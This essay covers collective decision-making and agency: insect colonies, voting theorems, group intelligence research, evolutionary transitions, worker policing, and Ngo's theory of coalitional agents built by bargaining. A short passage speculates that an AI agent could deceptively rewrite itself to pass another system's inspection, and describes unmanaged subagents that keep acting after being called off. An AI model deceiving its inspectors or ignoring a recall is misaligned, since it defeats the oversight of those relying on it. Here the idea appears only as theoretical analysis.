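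Still, a single worker can make the decision that a colony normally makes, as long as she can reach all the options in time, according to *Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies*. In *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) had ants choose the darker of two nests and varied the difference in brightness. Colonies did better than single ants when the nests were hard to tell apart. On the easiest choices, National Geographic's *Madness of crowds* reports, single ants were right 90% of the time and colonies only about 80%. This may be because recruitment can amplify an early mistake that a single ant would correct by comparing both nests.

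Recruitment can also make a group look irrational. In *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011) modelled groups whose members are more likely to choose what others have already chosen. The chance of picking the best option depended on how strongly members followed one another, and the ideal strength changed with the number of options. A group well suited to choosing between two nests might therefore change its preference when a third appears. Sasaki and Pratt's colonies resisted one kind of decoy, but other irrelevant options might still sway a group.

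### Eleven people and a vote

A group can be more accurate than its members even if they don't influence one another. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a theorem about majority votes on questions with one right answer and one wrong one. If each voter is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

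Suppose that eleven employees of the bread company vote on whether flour will cost more next month, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority is right if at least six of them are. Adding the chances of exactly six, seven and so on up to eleven gives:

0.221 + 0.236 + 0.177 + 0.089 + 0.027 + 0.004 ≈ 0.753

So the vote is right about 75% of the time, more often than any single voter. With 101 such voters, it would be right about 98% of the time. But if one of the eleven is a grain trader who is right 90% of the time, a majority vote is right only about 81% of the time, and the company should ask her instead.

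Votes are independent when one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If all eleven employees repeat the same newspaper's forecast, they are right only as often as the newspaper is, and adding more voters who repeat it doesn't help. Eleven copies of one language model could have the same problem.

Shared information can make a large group less accurate than one member. Suppose animals are choosing between two directions. They can all see a landmark that is right 55% of the time, and each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. Each animal has a 40% chance of following the landmark and otherwise follows its own clue. One animal alone is right 64% of the time, and a majority of five is right about 68% of the time. A very large group is right only 55% of the time, as often as the landmark, because when the landmark is wrong, only 42% of the members choose correctly and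 the majority is almost certain to be wrong. Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, likewise found that larger groups are often not more accurate.

### Are some groups generally more intelligent?

Votes and nest choices are single tasks. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists summarise as general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) tested whether groups show the same pattern. They put 699 people into 192 groups across two studies. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as brainstorming, visual puzzles, moral judgements and planning a shopping trip, then played draughts against a computer. The second used 152 groups of two to five people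 and ended with an architectural design task.

Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A single factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in the first study and 44% in the second. The next factor accounted for 18% and 20%. These figures resemble those for individual intelligence tests, where the main factor usually accounts for 30% to 50%. They are less impressive than they sound, because with five tasks the largest factor must account for at least 20% even if the scores are unrelated. The average correlation in the first study was a modest 0.28, which is enough on its own to produce a figure of about 42%. The researchers also used a stricter method, which gave 31% and 35%.

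More surprisingly, the members' own intelligence seemed to matter little. Across both studies, *c* correlated at 0.15 with the members' average intelligence, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation, and at 0.19 with the intelligence of the highest-scoring member. By contrast, it correlated at 0.52 with performance at draughts. Groups also scored higher when their members took more equal turns in conversation and were better at judging emotions from photographs of eyes. Groups with more women scored higher too, largely because the women did better on the eyes test. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* criticises the eyes test because many people score close to the maximum, which makes it hard to tell them apart.

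Other researchers soon challenged both findings. In 2017 Credé and Howardson re-examined existing data and questioned whether a general group factor was needed to explain them. The same year, Bates and Gupta found that members' average IQ scores "accounted for around 80% of group-IQ differences" (quoted in *High-performing teams*). If that is right, *c* mostly reflects the members' own intelligence. The gap between 2% and 80% is a substantive disagreement.

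Two analyses from 2021 point to different conclusions. Riedl and colleagues pooled data from many groups, and *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence* counts their work among several replications by Woolley and her collaborators. *g versus c*, a meta-analysis, covered 19 samples with 1,359 groups and sorted them by who had collected them. Woolley or her co-authors reproduced the factor in every attempt they made, while every independent attempt failed partly or completely. Only seven of the samples were independent, and those researchers may have used different tasks or conditions, so the pattern doesn't prove that the original result was wrong. But if groups have a general ability, other researchers should be able to find it too, and until they do so reliably, *c* is better treated as a hypothesis than as an established trait.

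Even a well-established *c* would show only that some groups are consistently better than others, not that groups can do what their members can't. Some groups could be consistently better than others even if every group did worse than its best member. *Collective intelligence in teams* treats the search for a general factor and the study of what teams gain by working together as separate lines of research. Woolley and colleagues gave the design task to 63 people working alone, but they used the results to see whether intelligence predicted individual performance, not whether groups beat individuals.

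### Why a good answer doesn't require a goal

The best evidence for group problem-solving comes from cases where each member has a small piece of the information and some procedure combines the pieces. A group can solve problems this way without wanting anything. The bread company's employees could post their forecasts to a clerk who counts them, without meeting or knowing that they are voting, and the majority would still be right 75% of the time. The clerk wants to know the price of flour, but the eleven forecasters have no shared aim. Woolley's groups did work together, but they played draughts because the researchers asked them to, and their scores measure how well they performed the task without showing whether they would have chosen one themselves.

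Bees are a harder case because no experimenter tells a swarm to find a home. Seeley and his colleagues compare the swarm to models of the brain in which groups of neurons gather evidence for different options and inhibit one another until one group reaches a threshold. McMillen and Levin go further and see no sharp distinction between a swarm and a brain. They acknowledge that a brain's parts mostly stay in place while a swarm's move around, but argue that a larger collective of either kind can search more of its surroundings for ways to reach a goal. If neurons can form an agent by these means, bees may be able to as well.

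But the similarity is in how a choice gets made, and a system can choose between options without having goals, as a coin-sorting machine does. A better test would be to disrupt the move, for example by sealing the chosen box just before the bees arrive. If they gathered again and resumed the search, the swarm would be changing its behavior to reach the same end, and there would be good reason to call it an agent. Even then, every bee in the swarm needs a dry hollow. For the swarm to have a goal of its own, as a company or a court might, it would have to pursue something that can't be inferred from what each member is trying to do, and the nest-box experiments didn't test for that.

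A swarm can also reach consensus without all its scouts agreeing in the everyday sense. A scout that stops dancing after several butts to the head may never have seen the winning site. The outcome still suits her, because the swarm has one queen and a bee that flies off to a different hollow has no future there. For a few days, at least, the bees have almost identical interests in where to live. Inside the hive their interests can conflict, since workers can lay eggs of their own, and other workers police them by eating those eggs.

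## What keeps the parts working for the whole: agreement, selection or control?

Bee colonies whose workers eat one another's eggs are still among the most cooperative societies in nature. Biologists explain these colonies with a theory that also explains bodies. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described how units that once reproduced independently repeatedly came to reproduce only as parts of something larger. Genes joined into genomes. One cell engulfed another, whose descendants became mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy. Cells joined into bodies, and insects joined into colonies whose workers rarely or never breed.

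Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, calls the result of such a transition an individual. Its parts depend on one another, act together to reproduce, and have little conflict. These criteria differ from those for being an agent. A company can be an agent without having offspring, while a simple clump of cells can reproduce as a unit without pursuing any goal flexibly.

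### Why parts come into conflict

Natural selection acts on the parts as well as on the whole. A part that multiplies faster than its neighbours leaves more descendants, at least for a while, even if it damages the whole. Levin similarly argues that evolution can exploit the abilities cells inherit but must also "tame" them.

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection should favour helping over breeding. His rule depends on relatedness, which measures how likely two individuals are to share a gene through common descent. For a young insect that could either rear siblings or leave and have offspring, selection favours helping when:

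*b* × *r*(siblings) > *c* × *r*(offspring)

Here *b* is the number of extra siblings she can rear by staying and *c* is the number of offspring she gives up. If her parents mate only with each other, her relatedness to both siblings and offspring is 0.5, so selection favors helping when *b* is larger than *c*. If her mother changes mates, the new siblings are half-siblings with a relatedness of 0.25, so selection favors helping only if the daughter can rear more than two of them for each offspring she gives up.

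In a body that grows from a single cell, relatedness among the cells is 1, and a skin cell loses nothing genetically by leaving reproduction to an egg cell. *Multicellularity in animals* compares this single-cell bottleneck to lifelong monogamy in insects, since both make helping as good as breeding. The bottleneck also limits the damage from mutations. A selfish mutant cell can spread among normal cells in one body, but if it founds the next body, all the cells there are selfish and have no normal cells to exploit.

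Many animals also set aside a germ line, the cells that will produce eggs or sperm, early in development. A mutant liver cell's descendants then can't reach the next generation, however fast the cell multiplies. Mitochondria need a different safeguard because their ancestors weren't related to the cells that engulfed them. Offspring usually inherit mitochondria from only one parent, which prevents mitochondria from both parents from competing inside the same cell.

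Biologists disagree about how much conflict had to be overcome. Jacobus Boomsma argues that conflict played almost no part in the origin of bodies or of insect colonies, because selection did not favour breeding over helping. Bourke agrees about bodies but not about colonies. A worker that replaces her mother as queen raises offspring instead of siblings and loses nothing, since her relatedness to each is 0.5. But her mother gets grandchildren instead of offspring, and her sisters get nieces and nephews instead of siblings, so in the simplest case their relatedness to the young falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Boomsma answers that colonies with a permanent worker caste evolved only from families that already excluded outside mates. Bourke doubts this, partly because bumblebee workers still have the organ in which a queen stores sperm.

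### Yeast selected for sinking

Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, observed some early steps towards a multicellular body in ten populations of baker's yeast, which normally lives as single cells. Each day they let the tubes stand for 45 minutes and moved the bottom hundredth of the liquid to fresh food. After a week they replaced the standing period with a quick spin in a centrifuge. Both methods favoured clumps, which sink faster than single cells. After 60 transfers, branching clusters shaped like snowflakes dominated all ten populations.

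Snowflake yeast forms clusters because new cells stay attached to the cells they bud from. *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* traces this to the loss of a single gene, *ACE2*. When a branch breaks off to start a new cluster, all its cells descend from the cell at its base. The branching shape thus puts every new cluster through a single-cell bottleneck, so the yeast needs no special defence against cheats.

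With selection for sinking, clusters had a 34% advantage over single cells. Without it, they seemed to do about 10% worse, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers then grew three populations of snowflakes for 35 transfers without selection for sinking, and no single-celled strain took over. A yeast cell in a snowflake can't separate from the others when conditions change. If the disadvantage is real, the clusters held together even though their cells would have done better apart.

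Ratcliff and colleagues tested whether selection was now acting on whole clusters. They started nine new populations from one that had already formed snowflakes, and gave each one 5, 15 or 25 minutes to sink before every transfer. After 35 transfers, the 5-minute populations sank about 20% faster than the others. Their clusters had also more than doubled in size at reproduction because they waited longer before shedding branches, which is a trait of the cluster that no single cell has.

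More cells also began to kill themselves. Dead cells make weak points where small branches can break off, so a large cluster can produce more offspring. In clusters that contained dead cells, the cell at the breaking point was dead 76% of the time, compared with the 6% expected by chance. Clusters taken after 14 transfers shed branches about 40% of their own size, while those taken after 60 shed branches less than 20% of their size. When the researchers used acetate to raise the share of dying cells in the early clusters from 0.2% to 2.7%, the branches shrank to less than 30% of cluster size, which is good evidence that the deaths cause the breaks. A dying cell does not benefit itself, but it helps to spread neighbours that carry its genes.

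Later experiments ran for much longer. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* reports that clusters became up to 20,000 times larger over 600 rounds of selection, and *Morphological Entanglement in Living Systems* describes branches that wrapped around one another in all five populations of a long-running experiment. Some traits can improve without close kinship. Over 24 weeks, settling speed rose twelvefold in yeast that clumps when separate cells stick together, but only 1.3-fold in snowflake yeast. But the sticky clumps form as the cells sink, so selection may have no lasting cluster to act on. In another yeast species, clusters evolved in all ten populations within ten rounds, but *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* found that single-celled free-riders survived alongside them.

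### Wasps and bees that eat eggs

Insect workers are less closely related than the cells of a snowflake, and many can still lay eggs. Their eggs are unfertilised and develop into males. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006) compared nine wasp species and the honeybee to find out whether workers hold back because of kinship or because other members of the colony destroy their eggs. They scored policing by how much lower a worker's egg's chance of survival was than a queen's egg's. They counted a worker as reproductive if she had active ovaries. Five of the ten species show the range:

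| Species | Relatedness among workers | Policing effectiveness | Reproductive workers, with queen | Reproductive workers, without queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| German wasp | 0.46 | 100% | 1.6% | 31.7% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Norwegian wasp | 0.71 | 94.1% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| *Polistes chinensis* | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

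Across all ten species, those with more effective policing had fewer reproductive workers, with a correlation of −0.94. In colonies with a queen, species whose workers were more closely related had more reproductive workers, the opposite of what kinship alone would predict. In colonies without a queen, where policing stops, species with more closely related workers had fewer reproductive workers, with a correlation of −0.79. Kinship seems to restrain workers from reproducing, but policing can restrain them much more.

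The evidence is less clear within each species. Losing the queen made a very large difference to worker egg-laying in honeybees and almost none in Norwegian wasps, even though policing destroys most of the eggs that Norwegian wasp workers lay. A colony without a queen is also dying, and its workers have no new siblings to rear, so they may start laying for reasons other than the end of policing.

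Ratnieks and Wenseleers, in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, calculate how many workers should lay if nobody stopped them. Suppose that *e* workers lay eggs, *w* workers don't, and *r* is the relatedness between sisters. In a large colony, a worker that switches to laying gains (1 − *r*)/*e* by replacing some of the colony's males with her own sons. She loses 2*r*/*w* because the colony has one worker fewer and rears fewer young. The gain and the loss are equal when:

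*e*/(*e* + *w*) = (1 − *r*)/(1 + *r*)

For honeybees, with an *r* of 0.3, the formula gives 54%. This is somewhat above the 36% found in colonies without a queen and far above the 0.07% found in colonies with one. If the queen mates only once, *r* is 0.75 and the formula gives 14%. So even among full sisters, a fair number should lay eggs unless something else stops them.

A honeybee worker has a genetic reason to police other workers' egg-laying. Her relatedness to the queen's sons is 0.25, but her relatedness to another worker's son averages only about 0.15 because the queen mates with about ten males. If the queen mated once, her relatedness to another worker's son would be 0.375 and the reason would disappear. Hornets police even though their queens usually mate once, so kinship can't be the whole explanation. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* describes another possibility,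 that egg-laying by workers makes the colony less productive and policing prevents the loss.

Adult honeybees also control whether their sisters become queens or workers. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate that about 56% of female larvae would develop into queens if they could choose, but workers ration the larvae's food and only about 0.01% do. In *Melipona*, a group of stingless bees, queens and workers grow in identical sealed cells, so adults can't use food to control which larvae become queens. Up to 20% of the females become queens, which is what the theory predicts for a species whose queen mates once. The colony needs only one or two, and the workers kill the rest.

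### Units that learn to switch together

In *An ability to respond begins with inner alignment*, Tissot, Levin and colleagues propose a way to form a larger agent without breeding or punishment. Each unit in their computer model can take one of two actions and picks the one that reduces its stress. The researchers added positive feedback on when the units respond, loosely like the weak coupling that brings oscillators into step. Groups of units then began, quite suddenly, to respond to outside stresses as single units did, and became better at solving problems.

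A small example, separate from their model, shows why timing might matter. Suppose ten people are carrying a long table and all face the wrong way. Each feels 2 points of stress from facing the wrong way, plus 1 point for every other person facing a different way from them. Anyone who turns alone loses 2 points of stress but gains 9, so nobody turns. If all ten turn at once, each loses 2 points and gains none.

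The model meets Kulveit's requirement that a theory should find the same type of object at each level, at least for a very simple type. Because it starts with units that already respond to stress, it explains how agency can grow but not how it began. Tissot and colleagues suggest a connection with cells that divide in step. But a model of timing doesn't explain what happens when one unit can gain at another's expense, so synchronised yeast cells would still need their bottleneck.

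### When agreement rests on a threat

Like List's villagers, cleaner fish and their clients can keep an agreement without forming a larger agent. The cleaners eat parasites from larger fish. If a cleaner bites one of these clients, the client chases it away or goes to a different cleaner next time. A honeybee worker that lays no eggs also keeps an agreement, in the sense that she would do no better by breaking it, because her sisters would almost certainly eat her eggs. Ratnieks and Wenseleers call this "enforced altruism" and explain that coercion works by changing what an individual gains or loses by being selfish.

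So the same arrangement can be called agreement or control, depending on what we compare it with. A worker does well to keep working if other workers would eat any eggs she laid, but the calculation suggests that many workers would do better by breaking the arrangement if they could lay eggs safely. Similarly, a prisoner in a locked cell can't do better by leaving, because leaving isn't possible. A useful test for agreement therefore has to specify what the parts could do if nobody stopped or punished them, and theories of bargaining need a similar baseline.

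Selection acting on the whole explains the yeast clusters better than any advantage to each cell does, since some of the cells die. The simulated flag in Hartl's experiments is an even clearer case, because its cells have no interests at all. But the policing that holds a honeybee colony together can evolve from the workers' own genetic interests, without selection on the whole colony. A worker that removes another worker's egg makes room for a brother, to whom she is, on average, more closely related than to the other worker's son.

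One way to combine these accounts is to treat the colony as a single individual only in matters where its members' interests coincide, which might include foraging but not the ratio of males to females. *The geometry of evolutionary conflict* challenges this division with a model in which conflict over one trait makes other traits worse, even ones on which every member has the same interest. This can happen when the same genes affect both traits, because the traits then can't evolve separately. The link is more direct in bees, where a larva that becomes an unneeded queen is a worker lost to foraging, so conflict over who breeds also reduces the colony's food supply.

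### How far can cooperation reach?

If selection holds larger agents together, their parts should cooperate to about the extent that they survive or fail together. Ants in a colony mostly survive or die together, so they mostly cooperate. The timing of selection should matter too. A company that no rival could bankrupt within ten years can make ten-year investments, but one that might fail next month can't.

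Human societies are hard to fit into this picture. Millions of people who are barely related can build a country that runs a space programme. Countries compete, but they are few, they seldom die, and they don't produce offspring that closely resemble them, so selection among countries is probably too weak to explain such cooperation. One suggestion is that agents that are intelligent enough generalise their values. A child who learns to be fair to her cousins may come to think that fairness applies to everyone, including people whose fate isn't tied to hers. This would explain cooperation on a larger scale than selection has produced, but not why some people extend their values to all humanity and others only to their own country.

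Punishment is a different explanation for cooperation. Ratnieks and Wenseleers cite a comparison of 15 small-scale societies, in which people cooperated more where they punished the uncooperative more, and an experiment in which the chance to punish increased cooperation. They suspect that people punish even when it leaves them worse off because humans evolved among people they would meet again, so punishing a cheat usually benefited the punisher later. This may explain cooperation in a village better than in a country of strangers, where people depend on courts and police whose honesty also needs explaining.

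The choice between shared values and enforcement also arises inside a single agent. A *managed* subagent works within limits set by the larger agent, which can redirect it, change it or stop it. An *unmanaged* subagent pursues its goals without these controls. Suppose the bread company sends a buyer to find rye flour and then decides to stop making rye bread. The company can call off a managed buyer, but an unmanaged one may keep buying, and may even take money from the wheat budget to do it. Rules strict enough to prevent this may also stop her from making a good deal that nobody foresaw. The company could instead choose a buyer who already shares its goals and let her use her judgement.

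Bodies and colonies differ in much the same way. A body grows from a single cell, so its cells' genetic interests already coincide and it needs less policing to keep them from competing. An insect colony has to manage workers whose interests only partly overlap, and some workers evade that control. Cape honeybee workers lay eggs that other workers fail to remove, possibly because the eggs chemically mimic a queen's. Some bumblebee workers kill the queen that eats their eggs.

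## Can agents bargain their way into a larger agent?

People form larger units on purpose when they found a company or marry, unlike honeybee workers, which never decided to form a colony. Artificial agents might one day merge on purpose too. If every member joins because it expects to gain, what will the union want? Economists have a well-known answer, in which the union is an agent of the same kind as its members. Ngo thinks this would require the members to trust one another far more than real agents can.

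### The weighted sum

The answer starts from the expected utility maximiser, an agent that picks the option with the highest average value, weighted by probability. If a baker values a quiet day at 4 and a busy day at 10, an even chance of either is worth 7 to her, and she prefers it to anything worth 6. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent behaves like this if its preferences obey four axioms. Completeness means that the agent can rank any two options, and transitivity means that its rankings don't go in circles. Continuity means that if one option ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is as good to the agent as the middle one. Independence means that mixing the same third possibility into two options doesn't change which of them the agent prefers. According to *On The Independence Axiom*, the first three are relatively uncontroversial, and independence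 contributes most to the result.

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi extended this to groups. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, states the theorem for options that involve risk. It assumes that the members and the group all maximise expected utility, and that the group respects any preference that all its members share, which economists call the Pareto principle. The group must then maximise

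*U* = θ₁*u*₁ + θ₂*u*₂ + … + θₙ*u*ₙ

where each *u* is a member's utility and each θ is that member's weight.

The proof assumes that if two gambles are equally good for every member, they are equally good for the group. The group's utility can therefore depend only on the members' utilities. A coin toss between two gambles gives each member the average of the two gambles' utilities, and it must do the same for the group. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant, because only a function of that form preserves averages.

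The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A member who multiplies all her utilities by 100 has the same preferences as before but a hundred times the influence, unless her weight shrinks to match. So the weights have to be set some other way, such as by bargaining. The theorem also assumes that the group maximises expected utility, which Ngo rejects.

### Ten cakes for Alice and Bob

Ngo imagines two expected utility maximisers, Alice and Bob, who each value cake linearly, so that a tenth cake is worth as much as the first. Say they have ten cakes, of which Alice gets *x*. If her weight is *a* and Bob's is *b*, the merged agent's utility is

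*ax* + *b*(10 − *x*) = 10*b* + (*a* − *b*)*x*

Alice gets every cake if *a* is larger than *b*, and Bob gets every cake if *b* is larger. Whoever gets nothing would refuse the arrangement. If the weights are equal, *x* makes no difference and the merged agent doesn't care who gets what, so it would give Alice's whole share to Bob for the smallest bribe, even though equal weights sound fair.

Alice and Bob could toss a coin for all ten cakes. But an expected utility maximiser can't prefer the toss to both of its outcomes, because the toss is worth the average of the two, which can't exceed the higher one. Whoever loses the toss also has a strong reason to break the deal. Ngo thinks the problem is that nothing protects their separate interests once they have merged. They may want the merged agent to value fairness between them, but a weighted sum of their utilities has no term for fairness.

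Critics replied that the example depends on an unusual taste for cake. If each cake is worth less than the one before, so that *x* cakes are worth √*x*, giving Alice and Bob equal weight leads to five cakes each. Their total value is about 4.47, compared with 3.16 if one person gets all ten. Even if every cake is worth the same, Alice and Bob could both gain from merging. Suppose their daily budget buys twelve of one person's cakes or ten of the other's, and Alice's and Bob's are equally likely to be the cheaper kind each day. Splitting the budget gives each of them 5.5 cakes a day on average. An agent that spends everything on the cheaper kind gives one of them twelve cakes and the other none each day, for an average of 6 each. Both should prefer that in advance.

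Ngo accepts this but says it stops working once the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Alice and Bob can each gain by lying about what their cakes cost. If Alice learns that her cakes will be the more expensive ones from now on, she has a strong reason to leave. Outsiders can also interfere, for example by offering the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which raises the question of whether Bob's money would then be spent on feeding Alice.

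### Bargaining over the rules

In 2025, Ngo set out an alternative called coalitional agency, in which an agent is a set of competing and cooperating subagents bound by a decision procedure. These subagents may have subagents of their own. They first bargain over how they will make decisions, and make the decisions later.

Bargaining theory usually deals with one decision at a time. The best-known solution, by the mathematician John Nash, picks the outcome that maximises the product of the members' gains over what each would get with no deal. If Alice and Bob are dividing ten cakes and would get nothing without a deal, they maximise *x*(10 − *x*), where *x* is Alice's share, and take five each. If Bob could bake four cakes by himself, they maximise *x*(6 − *x*), so Alice gets three and Bob gets seven. To settle all of a company's decisions this way, its founders would have to list every future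 situation in advance. Ngo thinks it is far more practical to bargain over a procedure that also covers situations nobody foresaw. A procedure might give each subagent sole charge of one kind of decision, pick a subagent at random, hold a vote, or let one subagent choose which other to delegate to.

He adds that the procedure should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each participant does best by being honest and following the rules. His example is the old method of sharing a cake, in which one person cuts and the other chooses. Alice cuts the cake into two pieces that she values equally, since Bob may take either, and both end up with at least half by their own measure. But if she knows his tastes, this honest cut isn't always her best move. Suppose the cake is half chocolate and half lemon, she likes both equally, and he likes only lemon. She can put slightly more than half of the lemon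 in one piece and everything else in the other. Bob takes the first piece, and Alice gets almost three quarters of the cake by her own measure.

Another problem is that requiring incentive compatibility may rule out very little. According to the revelation principle in economics, any procedure in which people behave strategically has an honest equivalent. If employees exaggerate their forecasts in a predictable way, the company can hire a clerk who takes honest forecasts and exaggerates them on each employee's behalf. Nobody then needs to lie, and the decisions are the same as before. So incentive compatibility isn't enough to identify good coalitions, and the theory must also explain which outcomes the members can reach and what they must give up to reach them.

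### Markets, auctions and votes

A procedure such as cutting and choosing has no beliefs or goals, which makes it an odd candidate for a larger agent. Ngo tries to solve this by also approaching coalitions through active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain is a hierarchy and each level predicts the activity of the one below. When a prediction fails, the brain can revise it or act to make it come true. In this theory, a goal is a prediction so rigid that acting is easier than revising it. For example, someone who firmly predicts that her hand will be on the cup moves her hand there.

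Ngo likes that this treats beliefs and goals as one kind of thing, but thinks it ignores conflict between goals. He treats a subagent as a roughly consistent cluster of beliefs and goals within the hierarchy. When clusters disagree, the usual method averages their predictions, giving more weight to the confident ones, which invites exaggeration. Suppose the bread company averages its buyer's and accountant's forecasts for the price of flour. If the buyer expects £500 a tonne and the accountant says £400, the buyer can say £600 to bring the average to £500. Ngo therefore replaces averaging with three mechanisms.

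For beliefs, he proposes a prediction market. Suppose a share pays £1 if flour gets dearer next month and costs 60p today. A trader who thinks the chance is 75% expects to make 15p on each share, and her buying pushes up the price, which serves as the group's belief. Traders can specialise in what they know and profit by removing contradictions. If shares in "flour gets dearer" sell for 60p and shares in "flour doesn't get dearer" for 50p, anyone can sell one of each for £1.10 and pay out £1 whatever happens.

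A market suits plans less well than predictions, because a trader can profit by predicting one part of a plan, but a plan succeeds only if one subagent controls all its parts. If the company adopts the plan whose sponsor claims the highest value, every sponsor will overstate the value. Ngo proposes an auction in which subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and collect the reward. A subagent that expects £5,000 from a new oven shouldn't bid £6,000 to install it. But it might sometimes overbid to mislead its rivals if it expects to profit from their confusion later.

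A market can't settle disagreements about values, because no future event will show which values were right. For these, Ngo proposes a vote by random ballot, an idea he takes from Toby Newberry and Toby Ord's work on moral uncertainty. Each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Voters have no reason to vote for anything but their favourite unless they can make side deals, which give them a reason to compromise. Suppose half of a woman's motives favour a job abroad and the other half favour staying at home. Each side values its own choice at 10, the other's at 0 and a six-month posting at 7. Each can expect 5 if both vote for their favourites, but gets 7 if both vote for the posting. A drawback, as Ngo points out, is that a side can win bigger concessions by starting from an extreme position.

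His main conjecture is that the two routes lead to the same design. Expected utility maximisers that bargained well over procedures would often end up with something like these markets, auctions and votes. Market prices would then be the coalition's beliefs, and election results would be its goals.

There is little evidence for this so far, and Ngo calls his own work vague and tentative. His best evidence is a result by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who showed that agents with different beliefs should bet their influence on their disagreements. Suppose two equal partners put the chance that flour prices will rise at 80% and 20%. If prices rise, the first should then have four times the influence of the second. Both accept the bet because both expect to win. This looks a lot like a prediction market, but Critch's result is about what an efficient deal contains. It doesn't cover auctions,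 votes, or whether the partners would report their beliefs honestly.

The idea also requires subagents that pass Ngo's test of situational awareness. In *Coalitional agency*, he argues that conflict inside a person is hard to describe without attributing such awareness to subagents. He finds it plausible in subagents as large as a worldview but less so in smaller ones. He also has to assume bargaining can change how an agent's goals develop, which may not be true of a neural network whose training adjusts it without its consent.

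### Would good bargainers become a single maximiser?

The most serious objection in the discussion of Ngo's proposal is about efficiency. A deal is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other deal would make one party better off without making another worse off. Two agents that can merge in any way they like should end up on the frontier, because otherwise some other merger would suit both better. Every point on the frontier maximises some weighted sum of their utilities.

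If Alice and Bob divide ten cakes, and each one's utility is the square root of the number of cakes they get, their utilities *A* and *B* satisfy *A*² + *B*² = 10, so the frontier is a quarter circle. Giving each of them five cakes maximises *A* + *B*, and giving Alice eight maximises 2*A* + *B*. If they agree on a point, they can build an expected utility maximiser with the matching weights. If each one's utility instead equals the number of cakes they get, the frontier is a straight line, and with equal weights every point on it ties. Alice and Bob can still toss a coin, with odds that reflect their bargain, and then become an agent that maximises the winner's utility. On this view, a coalition is at most a stage before its members become a single maximiser.

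Ngo replies that agents often can't get to the frontier without giving one of them dangerous power. Take a married couple in which each partner is responsible for some decisions. When they haven't had time to talk, their choices may clash, which keeps them off the frontier. They could get there if one of them made every decision and took full account of the other's wishes. But few people would agree to give up their share of the decisions, because the partner in charge could later ignore their wishes. Similarly, countries put up with the waste of democratic competition because they don't trust a dictator.

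Artificial agents might escape this problem. In a scheme that one critic credits to Tim Freeman, an AI system proves to another what program it runs by having a replacement built. Both systems supervise the construction and check that the replacement runs that program. The first system then gives the replacement all its resources and shuts down. Ngo answers that this helps agents merge only if their goals are written explicitly in their programs, and a neural network's goals are not. Even if the goals are explicit, an agent that falsely claims it will be furious without cake could rewrite itself to make the claim true, and then pass the inspection. A very intelligent system might detect this by studying the other's history, but Ngo expects agents to get better at deceiving as they get better at detecting deception.

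Simple, visible goals seem to make merging easier. Ngo gives the example of companies, which often merge and come close to having an explicit goal, shareholder value. Royal marriages could unite countries because the interests of two royal families were much easier to combine than those of two populations. Agents with complicated values may therefore find it harder to form coalitions, and may face pressure to simplify their values in order to join.

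Critics also doubt that a coalition of equals would last, since its members could pick a leader at random and let the leader decide everything. Ngo says picking a leader this way is very far from the frontier. In the example of the job abroad, it gives each side 5 when both could have 7. He concedes that coalitions can collapse into dictatorship, as countries do, but thinks countries that collapse tend to fall behind those that don't.

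Not every agent has to be a coalition. A basic chess program scores positions by a fixed method and searches through possible moves, pursuing a goal without any subagents. Ngo allows for such simple agents at the bottom of his hierarchy, where a subagent might only pick up a cup, scoring 1 if it succeeds within a second and −10 if it knocks the cup over. He thinks coalitions matter where nobody can calculate every consequence. In those cases, a subagent that has seen similar plans fail is useful even if it can't find the flaw in a clever new one.

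Even so, an ordinary agent could choose to listen to others and act as their coalition would wish, without having a coalition built into its design. Ngo replies that economists could in principle treat every company as a web of contracts between individuals, but would lose something by doing so. A firm's staff policy covers everyone in it at once, and people fight over what the policy should be. Those fights would be hard to understand by looking only at separate contracts. This is a good reason to study coalitions, but it doesn't show that agency has to be redefined in terms of them.

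### Is it irrational to want a coin toss?

If the independence axiom is false, a group can be rational without maximising a weighted sum. In *Geometric Rationality Is Not VNM Rational*, Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on theories of agency, rejects the axiom. ("VNM" stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern.) In symbols, the axiom says that for any options *A*, *B* and *C* and any probability *p* of getting *C* instead,

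*A* ⪯ *B* if and only if *pC* + (1 − *p*)*A* ⪯ *pC* + (1 − *p*)*B*

where ⪯ means "is no better than". Garrabrant's agents can strictly prefer a lottery to every one of its outcomes.

Multiplying agents' expected utilities, instead of adding them, can break the independence axiom. Suppose Alice and Bob each want a cake that they can't divide. Giving it to Alice scores 1 × 0 = 0 and giving it to Bob scores 0 × 1 = 0, so the pair are indifferent between these options. A fair coin toss for the cake scores ½ × ½ = ¼. Under the axiom, the pair should remain indifferent when each of the first two options is mixed with an even chance of giving Alice the cake. But the first mixture gives Alice the cake for certain, and the second is the fair toss, which they prefer.

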